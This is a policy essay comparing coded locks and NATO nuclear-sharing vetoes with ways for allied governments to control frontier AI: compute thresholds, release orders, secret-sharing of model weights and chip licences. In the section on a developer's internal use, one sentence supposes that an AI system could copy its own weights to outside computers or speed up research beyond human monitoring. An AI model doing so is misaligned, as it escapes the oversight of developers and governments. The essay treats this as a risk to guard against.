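A guard with a key keeps the means of firing at the weapon site, where an attacker can overpower him and a friendly crew can persuade him or deceive him with a false order. A code can be kept elsewhere. Suppose a colonel and twenty men seize a Jupiter site at night. Under the 1962 arrangements, they could take the American officer's three keys, open the safe and have all they need. If the warheads had coded locks and the code was in Washington, capturing the site and everyone on it would not give them the code. They might launch a missile, but its warhead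 would not explode. Cryptographic locks for AI systems also depend on keeping the secret that enables a machine separate from the machine.

A lock on the warhead is harder to bypass than one on the control panel. The Defense Department was also considering replacing the American officer's launch keys with a combination lock. The State Department observer pointed out that a determined crew could get rid of the officer, find the electrical circuit behind the lock and launch, though it would take longer. Wiesner wanted future locks built into the weapon's own electronics.

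The lock gave the president remote control only as long as he kept the code away from the weapon site. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the code, including the American custodian there. This reassured commanders who feared delay, but giving the custodian the code would have meant relying again on a guard with a key.

Wiesner offered five programmes. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter warheads and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, at about $23 million, and on 6 June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them.

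Holifield's committee, which had asked for the locks, now thought Kennedy was going too far. It had wanted protection against saboteurs and mutinous allies, and saw no need to risk delay with weapons wholly in American hands. Lemnitzer, who was about to take over as NATO's supreme commander, agreed, because nuclear explosions might destroy a headquarters or cut its communications, leaving American troops with weapons they couldn't fire. Holifield also objected that the administration wanted to treat all the allies alike, since he thought Congress had meant each country to be judged on its merits. The programme went ahead anyway, and in March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put it in the top category of government projects.

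The coded locks gave the allies no new say over the use of nuclear weapons. A PAL gave the American president negative control over allied crews, which he had previously held mostly on paper. Kennedy's order put the same locks on American-manned weapons in allied countries, but this gave allied governments no control over the American crews. Engineers could presumably have designed a lock that needed two codes, one from each government, but no ally held a code in any of Wiesner's five programmes. The locks did give a host government some protection against mutiny by its own officers. Otherwise, it could only withhold its firing key, as before.

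### Kennedy's order about the Jupiters

The Jupiters had no coded locks when the Cuban crisis began in October 1962, and even the smallest of Wiesner's programmes would not have finished until June 1963. While Cross readied the Thors during the crisis, Kennedy had to rely on a message to the American custodians who held the Jupiters' keys.

At a White House meeting, Kennedy pressed Paul Nitze, now an assistant secretary of defense, until Nitze agreed to repeat the orders to the commanders. According to an account on the History News Network, within an hour the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Maxwell Taylor, told the NATO commander to ensure that no one fired the Jupiters in Turkey or Italy without specific authorisation from the president. Even if an enemy attacked, the American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons if any attempt is made to fire them".

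This rule was stricter than Eisenhower's advance instructions to the American commander in Europe, but it would have been hard to carry out. Judging by the April inspection, the custodians could not have destroyed the warheads quickly, because they needed the host's help to reach them. They could have quickly prevented a launch only by shooting holes in the missile to drain its fuel or by wrecking the launch equipment with a grenade. Either would have meant a few Americans sabotaging an ally's missiles in front of its armed guards, possibly while the Soviet Union was attacking that ally.

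### The trade

On 27 October Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy said that if the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, the United States would promise not to invade the island and would remove the Jupiters from Turkey in "four or five months". The two men did not discuss the Jupiters in Italy, but according to the National Security Archive, the United States had to remove those too, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous.

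Only nine American officials knew of the bargain. Burr and Nuti list them in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson is not among them. The Turkish and Italian governments did not know either. On the day of the meeting, Raymond Hare, the American ambassador in Ankara, had seen a good case for removing the missiles but warned that the United States would lose a great deal if the Turks felt that it had traded their interests "to appease an enemy".

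After the United States made its secret promise to Moscow, State Department officials who did not know about it argued that the Jupiters could not be withdrawn without the consent of Italy and Turkey, unless Washington was prepared to be accused of breaking its agreements. Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who did know, signed their memorandum on 9 November. Burr and Nuti think he did so to placate them.

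McNamara raised the matter with the Italian defence minister, Giulio Andreotti, on 13 December, 47 days after the bargain, and with his Turkish counterpart, İlhami Sancar, the next day. He told them that the Jupiters were obsolete and dangerous and that Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would do the job better. Both claims were well founded, but he did not tell them the reason for the hurry. In January his colleagues agreed to speak of replacing the missiles, not withdrawing them, and to keep the 1 April deadline out of their messages because it might suggest a deal.

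Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor with no government post, visited Rome in mid-January and found that "almost everyone" he spoke to suspected an agreement with the Russians. President Antonio Segni complained that three months had passed before his government heard of the decision, so he may not have known about McNamara's talk with Andreotti. He told Kissinger that he had risked his political life to get the missiles accepted, and that McNamara was now using the Italian Communists' arguments. In Washington, Prime Minister Amintore Fanfani asked Kennedy and McNamara directly whether there had been a trade, and according to his diary, both denied it. Rusk gave a similar denial to a Senate subcommittee nine days later.

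The former officials did not fully acknowledge the bargain until 1989. But İsmet İnönü, who had led Turkey's government during the crisis, told parliament in 1970 that the country's leaders had learned in 1963 of a deal with the Soviet Union. Historians do not know how they found out.

### Why the keys did not help

Turkey's key could block a launch, which neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted, but it could not stop the United States from trading the missiles away. A veto on launching protects an ally only when the possessor wants to use the weapon. The trade may well have made Turkey safer, since the Jupiters were an obvious target, and Italy was already inclined to let its missiles go. But the two countries had accepted the risk of hosting the missiles when most of NATO refused, and they had no part in deciding what the United States would get for removing them.

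Italy and Turkey did have some influence over how the missiles were removed. They owned the missiles, which stood on their soil, and the Americans needed local crews to take them down. Fanfani agreed within two days of meeting Kennedy, and obtained a promise that the submarines would not be based in Italy. Turkey was slower to agree, and Sancar said that losing the missiles would leave his country in a condition of "aloneness". The foreign minister, Feridun Erkin, accepted the withdrawal in January but admitted that the generals had the final word, and American officials worried that they would stall.

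So Washington offered incentives for their cooperation. It had planned to cut military aid to Turkey to $120 million, but after Hare objected, it authorised an American general to negotiate on the basis of up to $150 million, without mentioning the figure. It offered early delivery of F-104 fighter-bombers if Turkey agreed to dismantle the Jupiters. It also sent a Polaris submarine to İzmir, where a newspaper welcomed it as the "Submarine which scares Soviets". Dismantling began in Italy on 1 April 1963 and in Turkey on 15 April. The last Turkish Jupiter came down on 24 April, just under six months after the bargain.

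Both governments tried to transfer their veto to Polaris, the submarine-launched missile that replaced the Jupiters. Andreotti told the American ambassador that two keys for Polaris would be the "optimum solution", but accepted that this was not practical in the short term. Turkish ministers asked for Turkish crews on the submarines, which Hare regarded as a "grotesque" misunderstanding. The Americans refused, and offered the allies a part in choosing targets and, for Turkey, a tour of the submarine. Britain did much better. When the United States abandoned Skybolt, a missile Britain had been counting on for its bombers, Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in December and obtained Polaris for Britain's own force.

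Italy and Turkey thus lost their veto over the missiles' use when submarines that did not need their consent replaced them. Turkey could still expect to help deliver American bombs with its new F-104s. But Kennedy had insisted on coded locks for those bombs, and in January 1963 American officials expected the locks to be fitted only later that year, so the aircraft would arrive before the bombs.

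## What NATO nuclear sharing lets allies refuse

The F-104s that Washington offered Turkey in place of its Jupiters were part of an arrangement that still exists, which NATO calls nuclear sharing. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, and several allies keep their own aircraft and crews ready to drop them. These aircraft are "dual-capable", meaning they can carry conventional or nuclear weapons. According to NATO, the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the bombs.

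An ally in this arrangement no longer has a key to turn, but its pilots, its runway and its seat on a committee each let it refuse something different.

### The bombs and their hosts

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, since updated for 2026) estimates that the United States has 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at six or seven bases in Europe. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey are the five established hosts, and Britain may be a sixth. Governments keep the exact numbers secret. In 1971 there were more than 7,000 American nuclear weapons in Europe, so the hosts once had far more to withhold.

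The breakdown by base below comes from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*.

| Base | Estimated bombs | Who would deliver them |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian crews |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch crews |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German crews |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian crews |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American crews |
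| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American crews, who would have to fly in |

Allied crews would therefore deliver 40 to 60 of the bombs, and American crews about as many. If every allied pilot stayed on the ground, about half of the bombs in Europe would still have American crews assigned to them.

The bombs sit in vaults that sink into the floors of aircraft shelters, each of which holds up to four bombs. At Kleine Brogel, an American squadron guards and maintains them and would hand them to the Belgian air force if ordered. This custody is much tighter than a single American airman could provide at a Jupiter site. The bombs also have coded locks.

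Each host has a stockpile agreement with Washington covering the storage, custody and release of the weapons, and a more detailed technical agreement between the two air forces. Some of the technical agreements' code names are publicly known, such as Pine Cone for Belgium and Stone Ax for Italy, but the details are highly classified. Belgium and the Netherlands may or may not have a written right of consent like the one Italy obtained in 1962.

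### From a request to a release

NATO has never published the full procedure for using these bombs. Official statements and older documents suggest roughly the following steps.

1. A military commander asks for permission to use nuclear weapons, or a government proposes it. The request would probably start with a commander at the front and pass up through NATO's senior commanders.
2. The allies discuss the proposal and give their views. NATO now assigns nuclear consultation to the Nuclear Planning Group, in which every ally except France takes part.
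3. The Nuclear Planning Group gives "explicit political approval", a condition that NATO set out in a factsheet in 2022.
4. The American president authorises the use of the bombs. Under the factsheet, the British prime minister must authorise the mission as well.
5. NATO's supreme commander in Europe orders the mission. At the bases with allied crews, the American custodians release the bombs to the host's air force.
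6. The allied government lets its aircraft take off.

Kristensen and colleagues find it unclear why the president would need a British prime minister's authorisation to release American bombs. NATO may have meant to cover British weapons in the same sentence, because Britain has assigned its nuclear forces to NATO's defence since 1962.

The third step looks like a veto for everyone, because the group decides by consensus and any one government could withhold approval. NATO has 32 members, and all except France would have to agree. As an illustration, if each of those 31 governments had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing and decided independently, all 31 would agree only about 4 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance each, they would all agree about 73 per cent of the time. Real governments would influence each other, and an attack on one of them would push most of them towards the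 same decision, so the true odds could be a lot better. But Kristensen and colleagues find it hard to imagine all the allies agreeing unless an enemy had already used nuclear weapons against a member. Majnemer doubts that even this would guarantee agreement. After a limited nuclear strike, or in a war that Russia was losing, some governments might prefer to respond with conventional weapons.

If the group refused, the president could still act outside NATO, which owns no nuclear weapons and cannot launch any. He would lose the alliance's endorsement and perhaps some practical help. The Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary, Poland and two other countries have agreed to support nuclear missions with conventional forces, for example by refuelling aircraft in flight or attacking enemy air defences. Majnemer notes that these allies might withhold support from a mission NATO had not approved, but that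 some might help anyway and American forces could do the same work. So the group's approval seems to determine whether a strike is a NATO operation, but to have much less effect on whether it happens.

On a policy page updated in May 2026, NATO claims that the allies keep political control of all aspects of its nuclear deterrence "at all times and under all circumstances", and also that the United States has absolute control of the bombs. Both can be true only if political control means something weaker than the power to stop an American president. The page does not repeat the 2022 condition of explicit approval, but NATO has probably not dropped it, since the British defence minister Luke Pollard, in a written answer quoted by UK Defence Journal, still described the mission as one that the Nuclear Planning Group must authorise.

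### How the allies gained a voice

The promise of consensus is surprising because American governments refused anything like it during the early Cold War. The allies repeatedly asked the United States to assure them that it would not use its nuclear weapons without consulting them, but the US government maintained that no president would give others a veto.

The United States and its allies settled on the Athens Guidelines in May 1962. The United States agreed to consult its allies before releasing nuclear weapons "if time permitted", and the allies acknowledged that the possibilities for consultation in a nuclear crisis would probably be "extremely limited". The joint decision formula for British bases had a similar escape clause. In practice an American president would judge whether there was time, and he could most easily decide there was none during a sudden attack, when the allies had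 most at stake.

The Multilateral Force, which Washington promoted in the early 1960s, would have given allies more than consultation. Several NATO countries would have jointly owned a fleet armed with Polaris missiles and supplied crews of mixed nationality for it. The participants could not agree on whose votes could block firing. If every member had a veto, an enemy might doubt that the fleet would ever fire. If only the United States had one, the Europeans would be paying for missiles whose use they could neither order nor block. Majority voting, which Klaus Knorr proposed in 1963, could have let other countries fire the missiles over American objections, and the Soviet Union was determined to keep West Germany from gaining any such power. The project lapsed in the mid-1960s without an agreement.

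NATO officials had called schemes like this "hardware" solutions because they gave allies a share in the weapons themselves. The alternative was "software", meaning consultation, planning and training. The main piece of software was the Nuclear Planning Group, founded in December 1966. The defence ministers of seven countries attended its first meeting, in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. According to NATO, only seven allies sat on the group at a time. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and the other eligible countries took one-year turns in the remaining three. Italy, which had lost its Jupiters four years earlier, thus gained a permanent place in discussions of American plans, while Turkey had to share a rotating one.

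West Germany wanted more than a seat in NATO's nuclear planning. NATO would probably have used many of its nuclear weapons on German territory to stop an invasion, so the West German government had reason to fear both that the Americans would not use them and that they would use too many. In 1968 it reached an understanding with Washington about weapons used from or on its soil. Majnemer describes this as a limited consultation agreement, which was weaker than the consent Italy had obtained in 1962, even though Italy had much less at risk.

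In the same year, NATO agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the country most directly affected. The rule applied to countries that hosted the weapons or provided the aircraft, and also to the country that provided the warheads, usually the United States. It gave no country a formal veto, and NATO did not specify how much weight these views would carry. If West Germany had opposed a strike that the United States favoured, both countries' views would have carried special weight, and the US president would still have controlled the bombs.

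### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty limits how much control the United States can give its allies over nuclear weapons. Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer the weapons, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive either. An allied veto fits fairly easily within these promises, because it lets an ally prevent a launch but not start one. The dispute is about whether the treaty allows allied pilots to carry American bombs in wartime.

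Defenders of sharing rely mainly on the drafting history of the treaty's Articles I and II. Kristensen and colleagues write that the Soviet Union made clear in 1966 that it had no objection to software arrangements in NATO, and that the United States assured it that Washington would never give up its veto over launching American weapons. The two governments then wrote the articles together to fit NATO's existing arrangements and to meet the Soviet demand that West Germany get no control over nuclear weapons. American officials also argued at the time that no transfer happens while the bombs are in American custody, and that the treaty would no longer apply once the allies had decided to go to war. In a 2020 factsheet, NATO described sharing as older than the treaty and "fully consistent" with it.

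Critics answer that the articles contain no exception for war, and that a promise never to transfer nuclear weapons means little if it lapses just when someone would want to transfer one. Allied crews also train for the handover in peacetime. Two governments agreed on this reading, but many more signed the treaty. PIR Center, a Russian research institute, asks in *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025) whether the Soviet Union or other signatories ever accepted all the elements of NATO sharing. Over the past decade, Russia has repeatedly accused NATO of violating both articles.

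The defenders have a stronger case than the critics about what the drafters intended, but a weaker one about the wording. Russia weakened its charge in March 2023, when President Vladimir Putin announced that he would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. He pointed out that the United States had done the same with its allies for decades, and claimed that Russia would not be violating its obligations.

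President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus says he has a veto over any Russian nuclear weapons in his country, and that if he or Belarus does not want something, "it means it will not happen". Kristensen and colleagues find it unclear how much influence he has. According to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe*, it was still uncertain by December 2025 whether Russia had sent any warheads.

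### What a host can block

News reports conflict on whether allies have a say in using the shared weapons. *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) says any use requires permission from both the ally and Washington. *Ευρώπη σε νέα εποχή αποτροπής* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, says only Washington can authorise it. The reports may be describing different decisions, because only the US president can release a bomb for use, but he cannot order a Belgian pilot to take off with it.

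Host countries can refuse only a very small share of the American arsenal. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) puts the United States' deployed warheads at about 1,770. Of these, about 1,370 are on ballistic missiles in submarines and silos, 300 are at bomber bases in the United States, and only 100 are in Europe. If every host closed its bases and the United States complied, the president would still have about 94 per cent of his deployed warheads.

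The hosts do not all have the same power over the bombs on their soil. Italy could refuse to deliver the bombs at Ghedi, because the mission would need Italian crews. At Aviano the Americans have both the bombs and the aircraft, so to stop a mission Italy would have to close its airspace or obstruct an American unit. Turkey has no crews assigned to the bombs at Incirlik, but it doesn't allow the United States to base bombers there permanently. The Americans would have to fly aircraft in to collect the bombs, and Turkey could refuse to let them in, an option Italy lacks at Aviano.

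If a host government seemed likely to refuse, Washington could also try to fly the bombs to a more willing country first. Recently built large paved areas at Volkel and Kleine Brogel appear to be for the C-17A, the only transport aircraft authorised to move the US Air Force's nuclear weapons. The Dutch, for example, could deny the Americans permission to leave, but blocking the runway would mean confronting US forces over US weapons.

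Grounding their own pilots takes less nerve, and some hosts might well do it. Majnemer cites a survey of German and Dutch opinion in which a majority opposed using nuclear weapons even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. The hosts are also farther from Russia than Poland and the Baltic states are, so they may worry more about escalation than about invasion. From 2008, legal guidelines for German soldiers prohibited them from taking part in the use of nuclear weapons, although German pilots trained to deliver them. The 2018 revision reportedly left out the prohibition.

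But hosts have been reluctant to end the arrangement in peacetime, when refusing is much easier. In January 2020, the Belgian parliament narrowly rejected a resolution to remove the bombs. In Germany, two of the three parties that formed a government in 2021 had campaigned for removal, but the coalition agreement kept the bombs. Majnemer suggests that allies may now avoid even questioning the procedures, for fear that President Trump would respond by withdrawing American forces.

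### Britain's return to the mission

Britain announced in June 2025 that it would join the sharing mission with twelve F-35A aircraft bought from the United States. It plans to base them at RAF Marham in Norfolk, and Kristensen and colleagues expect American bombs there from the mid-2030s. Pollard told Parliament that the United States would keep control and custody of the bombs, and that the prime minister would always have the right "to participate, or not participate".

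This is close to Project E, which the RAF ended in its strategic force because it did not want to depend on an American decision. Britain can accept that dependence more easily now because it has its own submarines. A prime minister could refuse to take part in an attack, but that would keep only twelve aircraft and their crews out of it. In a report, Salisbury CND, a local anti-nuclear campaign group, calls the purchase more a diplomatic gesture than a military necessity, because other European allies already provide the same capability.

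The United States may already have returned nuclear bombs to Britain. *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, a Substack post by walberque, argues that it moved an unknown number to the base between 15 and 18 July 2025, openly enough for its allies to notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* accepts that the signs are strong but cites budget documents that cast doubt on whether the base was ready. Neighbouring governments, as well as the public, may have to infer such a move from aircraft flights, which suggests they might learn little in a crisis.

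In July 2025 Britain and France also issued the Northwood Declaration, which planned closer cooperation between their nuclear forces but gave neither a veto over the other. According to UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*, Pollard told Parliament that coordination with France would not weaken national control and that only the prime minister could authorise the use of British weapons.

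### The French offer

France offers its partners a closer connection to its nuclear forces but no say over their use. On 2 March 2026, at the submarine base of Île Longue, President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy called "forward deterrence". France might temporarily send aircraft with nuclear weapons to allied countries. Its partners could take part in exercises and support French forces with radars, air defences and long-range conventional weapons. But France would not share decisions about the use of its nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Macron says France will allow temporary deployment of nuclear-armed jets* (2026). Macron also ruled out letting German aircraft carry French bombs, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Macron unveils expansion of France's nuclear arsenal*.

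France's partners can refuse less than allies that host American bombs can. They can keep French aircraft off their territory and withhold their own radars and fighters. But none of their pilots would deliver a French bomb, and French aircraft would visit only temporarily, so the aircraft might already have flown home by the time a partner objected. France's missile submarines operate without any partner's help.

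Florian Galleri, a nuclear deterrence specialist quoted in the Associated Press's *Inside Macron's new deterrence strategy* (2026), sees a contradiction in the policy. He argues that a collective European defence requires joint planning, and that France cannot carry out a nuclear strike without consulting a partner. France would probably have to consult a partner before launching a strike from that partner's airfield, since it would need the runway and the airspace, but Macron could order a missile launch from a French submarine in the Atlantic without consulting anyone.

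The scheme has grown anyway. France and Germany set up a nuclear steering group in March, according to the Atlantic Council's *What Macron’s changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security*. In July a nuclear-capable French Rafale visited Nörvenich, a German air base near Cologne, Höller (2026) reports in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*. German troops were due to take part in a French nuclear exercise for the first time later in the year.

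By October ten countries had joined. Macron had named eight in March (Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark), and Finland and Norway were added later. Italy declined, and the Baltic states were not included. France has not given any of its partners an explicit guarantee. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said his government thought it would be useful "to get information, to be involved in it", a modest and probably achievable aim. Stokes (2026), at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella* that the policy can strengthen European security only if Paris coordinates carefully with NATO allies, and lists friction over basing among the dangers.

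### Whether planning buys influence

Stubb's remark is close to NATO's main argument for sharing. As quoted by Ta Nea, NATO says sharing lets allies without nuclear weapons shape the alliance's nuclear policy and planning, and so protect themselves without acquiring weapons of their own.

A president in a crisis is likely to choose from plans that officers prepared years earlier, so an ally without a veto can still influence the choice by getting those plans changed in peacetime. Suppose a Dutch official objects to a plan that would use four bombs near a city, and the planners replace it with one that uses a single bomb on a remote airfield. The Netherlands has then affected what the president is likely to do without having to defy Washington in the middle of a war, which allies have generally found hard.

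Some evidence suggests that allies influence where the weapons are. Public opposition to the bombs was high in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands for decades after the Cold War, but Majnemer writes that politicians there quietly deferred to Poland and the Baltic states, which wanted the weapons to stay in Europe. Poland is now asking for a larger role but denies any plan to host bombs. Its deputy defence minister called hosting them "an extremely serious matter", the Associated Press reported. Governments would hardly compete for a role they thought was worthless, but they may value it more as a sign of American commitment than as a way to change American plans.

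Allied influence over the use of the weapons is much harder to show. NATO has never released a nuclear weapon for use, so nobody knows whether a president would wait for the Nuclear Planning Group or change his mind because of it. The alliance rehearses the mission every year in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. One year's exercise involved 14 countries and up to 60 aircraft, without live weapons. Exercises can test crews and communications, but not what would happen if a minister refused a real request and the president disagreed. Even the communications may not work. In 1989 the Australian scholar Desmond Ball found it difficult to imagine a system more complex than NATO's or less able to respond in time. In November 2024 NATO approved an initial $500 million to modernise its systems for nuclear command, control and consultation.

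Because the plans are secret, even peacetime influence is hard to verify. After meeting in Brussels in 2026, the group's ministers published a statement in which they agreed to modernise capabilities and strengthen planning, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*. Outsiders cannot tell from such a statement which ally asked for what, or whether the United States gave up anything it wanted.

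An ally also may not need to host bombs to be consulted. In 2023 the United States and South Korea created a Nuclear Consultative Group to discuss American nuclear policy and planning, although the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. Britain has had a permanent seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group since 1967 and kept it through the years when there were apparently no American bombs in the country. Any evidence that the twelve F-35As give Britain more influence over American plans will almost certainly be classified.

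## What a lock on frontier AI would have to stop

An ally that wants to veto a nuclear strike knows it has to stop the order or the launch. Frontier AI has no single equivalent step, because a developer trains a system for weeks or months, has its own staff use it, sells access to the public and perhaps supplies it to soldiers and police. An ally could ask for a veto over any of these acts, but a lock that stopped one might not affect the others.

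### Which act to block

A large training run is the easiest act to define in advance, because engineers can measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations it uses (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²², in order to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans at everything. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would require approval only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the first paper's threshold for a ban, because its aim is for a group of countries to build such systems together.

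Training also takes long enough that an ally could learn of a run halfway through and still ask for a halt. But it isn't always clear when a run begins, because developers go on training finished systems and may not count each addition as a new run. One remedy would be to require approval each time the total computing power used in training grows by a set factor. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that developers already had testing rules of this kind in 2025. OpenAI's rules called for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute" (the training total, adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would therefore require six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, and an ally could ask for a say at each round.

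A government may not know when a developer in its country begins a training run. A 2023 order by President Biden required American companies to report plans for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until it was revoked in January 2025. But a run of that size is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues point out that it needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that governments can trace chip sales, monitor power consumption and listen to whistleblowers. An ally with good intelligence services could plausibly discover such a run without being told.

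A developer's own use of its system is much harder to block. Staff can start using a system as soon as it is useful, even before training ends, and they give it thousands of small tasks that nobody outside sees. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that at this stage a thief could steal the weights, the developers could misuse the system, or the system could copy its own weights to outside computers or speed up AI research beyond what people can monitor. For an American government project, the report recommends a board with legal authority to approve both the training of new models and any expansion of a system's permissions. The rule on permissions would create an otherwise missing opportunity to block use, since the system could not, for example, access a new network until the board had voted. An ally with a seat on the board would still depend on the staff to report honestly what the system was doing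 between votes.

A public release happens on a known date, and in June 2026 the American government showed that it could easily undo one. Three days after Anthropic launched a model called Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter ordering the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, "by any foreign national", including its own foreign employees (quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). Anthropic cut off all its customers the next day to avoid problems in complying. The government relaxed the order on 26 June and lifted it a few days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic kept the weights throughout, and its American staff could presumably still use them.

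Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic sells access to the models and runs them on computers it controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Forethought therefore lists the release of weights separately from the decision to deploy a model.

No ally has a power like Lutnick's over an American release. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that its own testers considered a serious risk for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The minister named no such power and said that the government believed in regulating AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The European Union's AI law covers models placed on its market. But the law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, finds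 it unclear whether the law would reach a model blocked in Europe but used to hack European systems, and notes an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. An ally can therefore keep a model off its own market, much as a host country can close its airbases.

Military and police use gives an ally the least opportunity to intervene. A ministry signs a contract on a particular day, but afterwards the system may sort intelligence reports or search police records many times an hour, mostly in secret. An ally would probably learn of a given use only if its own forces or data were involved, and could then refuse to take part. Britain's Procurement Act, which the minister cited in his answer, lets the government exclude risky suppliers from its own public contracts. Like grounding British pilots, this would restrict Britain's own participation but would not stop an American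 agency from using the same system.

### Splitting the key to the weights

One form of second key for AI is a lock on the model weights. The developer encrypts the weights and divides the decryption key among several governments. How the developer divides the key determines how many governments are needed to decrypt the weights.

A small example shows the method. Suppose the key is the number 5, and the United States, Britain and Japan are to hold shares of it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that the count returns to 0 after 16, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Whoever sets up the lock picks a second number at random, here 3, and uses the line 5 + 3x to work out the shares:

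- The United States receives the value at x = 1, which is 8.
- Britain receives the value at x = 2, which is 11.
- Japan receives the value at x = 3, which is 14.

The key is the line's value at x = 0. Any two shares determine the line and so reveal the key. The United States and Japan, for instance, can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so they subtract 3 from 8, the value at x = 1, and get the key, 5. Britain alone learns nothing from its 11, because every possible key has a line that passes through Britain's point and gives that key. If the key were 10, the line 10 + 9x would give 28 at x = 2, which is 11 modulo 17. A real key would be a far larger number, so guessing it would be hopeless.

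This two-of-three lock does not give Britain a veto, because the United States and Japan can combine their shares and unlock the weights without it. Keeping the weights locked takes two refusals. Britain and Japan could also unlock the weights over American objections. That would give them positive control, which the United States has never given allies over its warheads.

A three-of-three lock does give each government a veto, because it opens only with all three shares. The simplest version uses addition modulo 17. The United States and Britain receive random numbers, say 9 and 12, and Japan receives the number that makes the total equal the key. If the key is 5, Japan's share is 1, because 9 + 12 + 1 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. Any two governments that pool their shares still know nothing about the key, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 16.

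If any k of n shares open a lock, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to keep it shut. Forethought proposes, "if technically feasible", to distribute encrypted parts of the weights among nine founding countries and to require two-thirds of them for decryption. With one part per country, any six could unlock the weights, and four would have to refuse to keep them locked. The scheme is meant to stop the United States from unlocking the weights alone, but it would also let six of the eight other countries unlock them without the United States. An American government would probably reject that. It could insist on an extra share that is always required, with the threshold applying only among the allies, so that no combination of allies could run the model on their own.

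Splitting a key among governments is mathematically sound, but it protects the weights only until someone unlocks them. Chips ordinarily need the weights in readable form to run a model, so once the governments have combined their shares, whoever controls the computers can save an unencrypted copy and never need permission again. Permission to use one coded warhead does not give this lasting access, because the warhead is used up and the next one has its own lock.

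In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) suggested giving each party a different portion of a model's weights, so that the model could run without ever being put together in one place. They tested how much retraining a party with all the training data but only some of the weights would need to restore the model's performance. Restoring performance was harder for systems that learn by trial and error in games than for systems that learn to label images, and it depended more on which weights were missing than on how many. They concluded that the method might work where training is very expensive.

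*Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) applies a related idea to the type of model behind today's chatbots. Several servers each run a few of the model's layers, and as long as one server follows the protocol, the others cannot reconstruct the whole model. The design is meant to keep the weights and users' questions private, but it could also give an ally a lasting veto. If Britain alone held an essential layer, it could stop the model by switching off its server.

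None of this is close to ready for a frontier system. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed shared control of a model as an unsolved problem, with little earlier work on splitting models for that purpose. The closest thing to a working example is a trial described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to test an Anthropic model on biology questions without showing Anthropic the questions, and Anthropic did not want to reveal the model's weights. OpenMined, a non-profit, put both inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side could look into, and the test itself ran in under two hours. The trial showed that a government and a company can jointly control one evaluation, but engineers would have to scale up the set-up for the largest models,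 and Anthropic still had its own copy of the model outside the enclave.

### Licensing the chips

The other form of second key is a lock on the chips that run the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence, in the form of a cryptographic key, that would unlock a set amount of computation. When the chip had used that up, it would shut down or slow until its operator obtained another licence.

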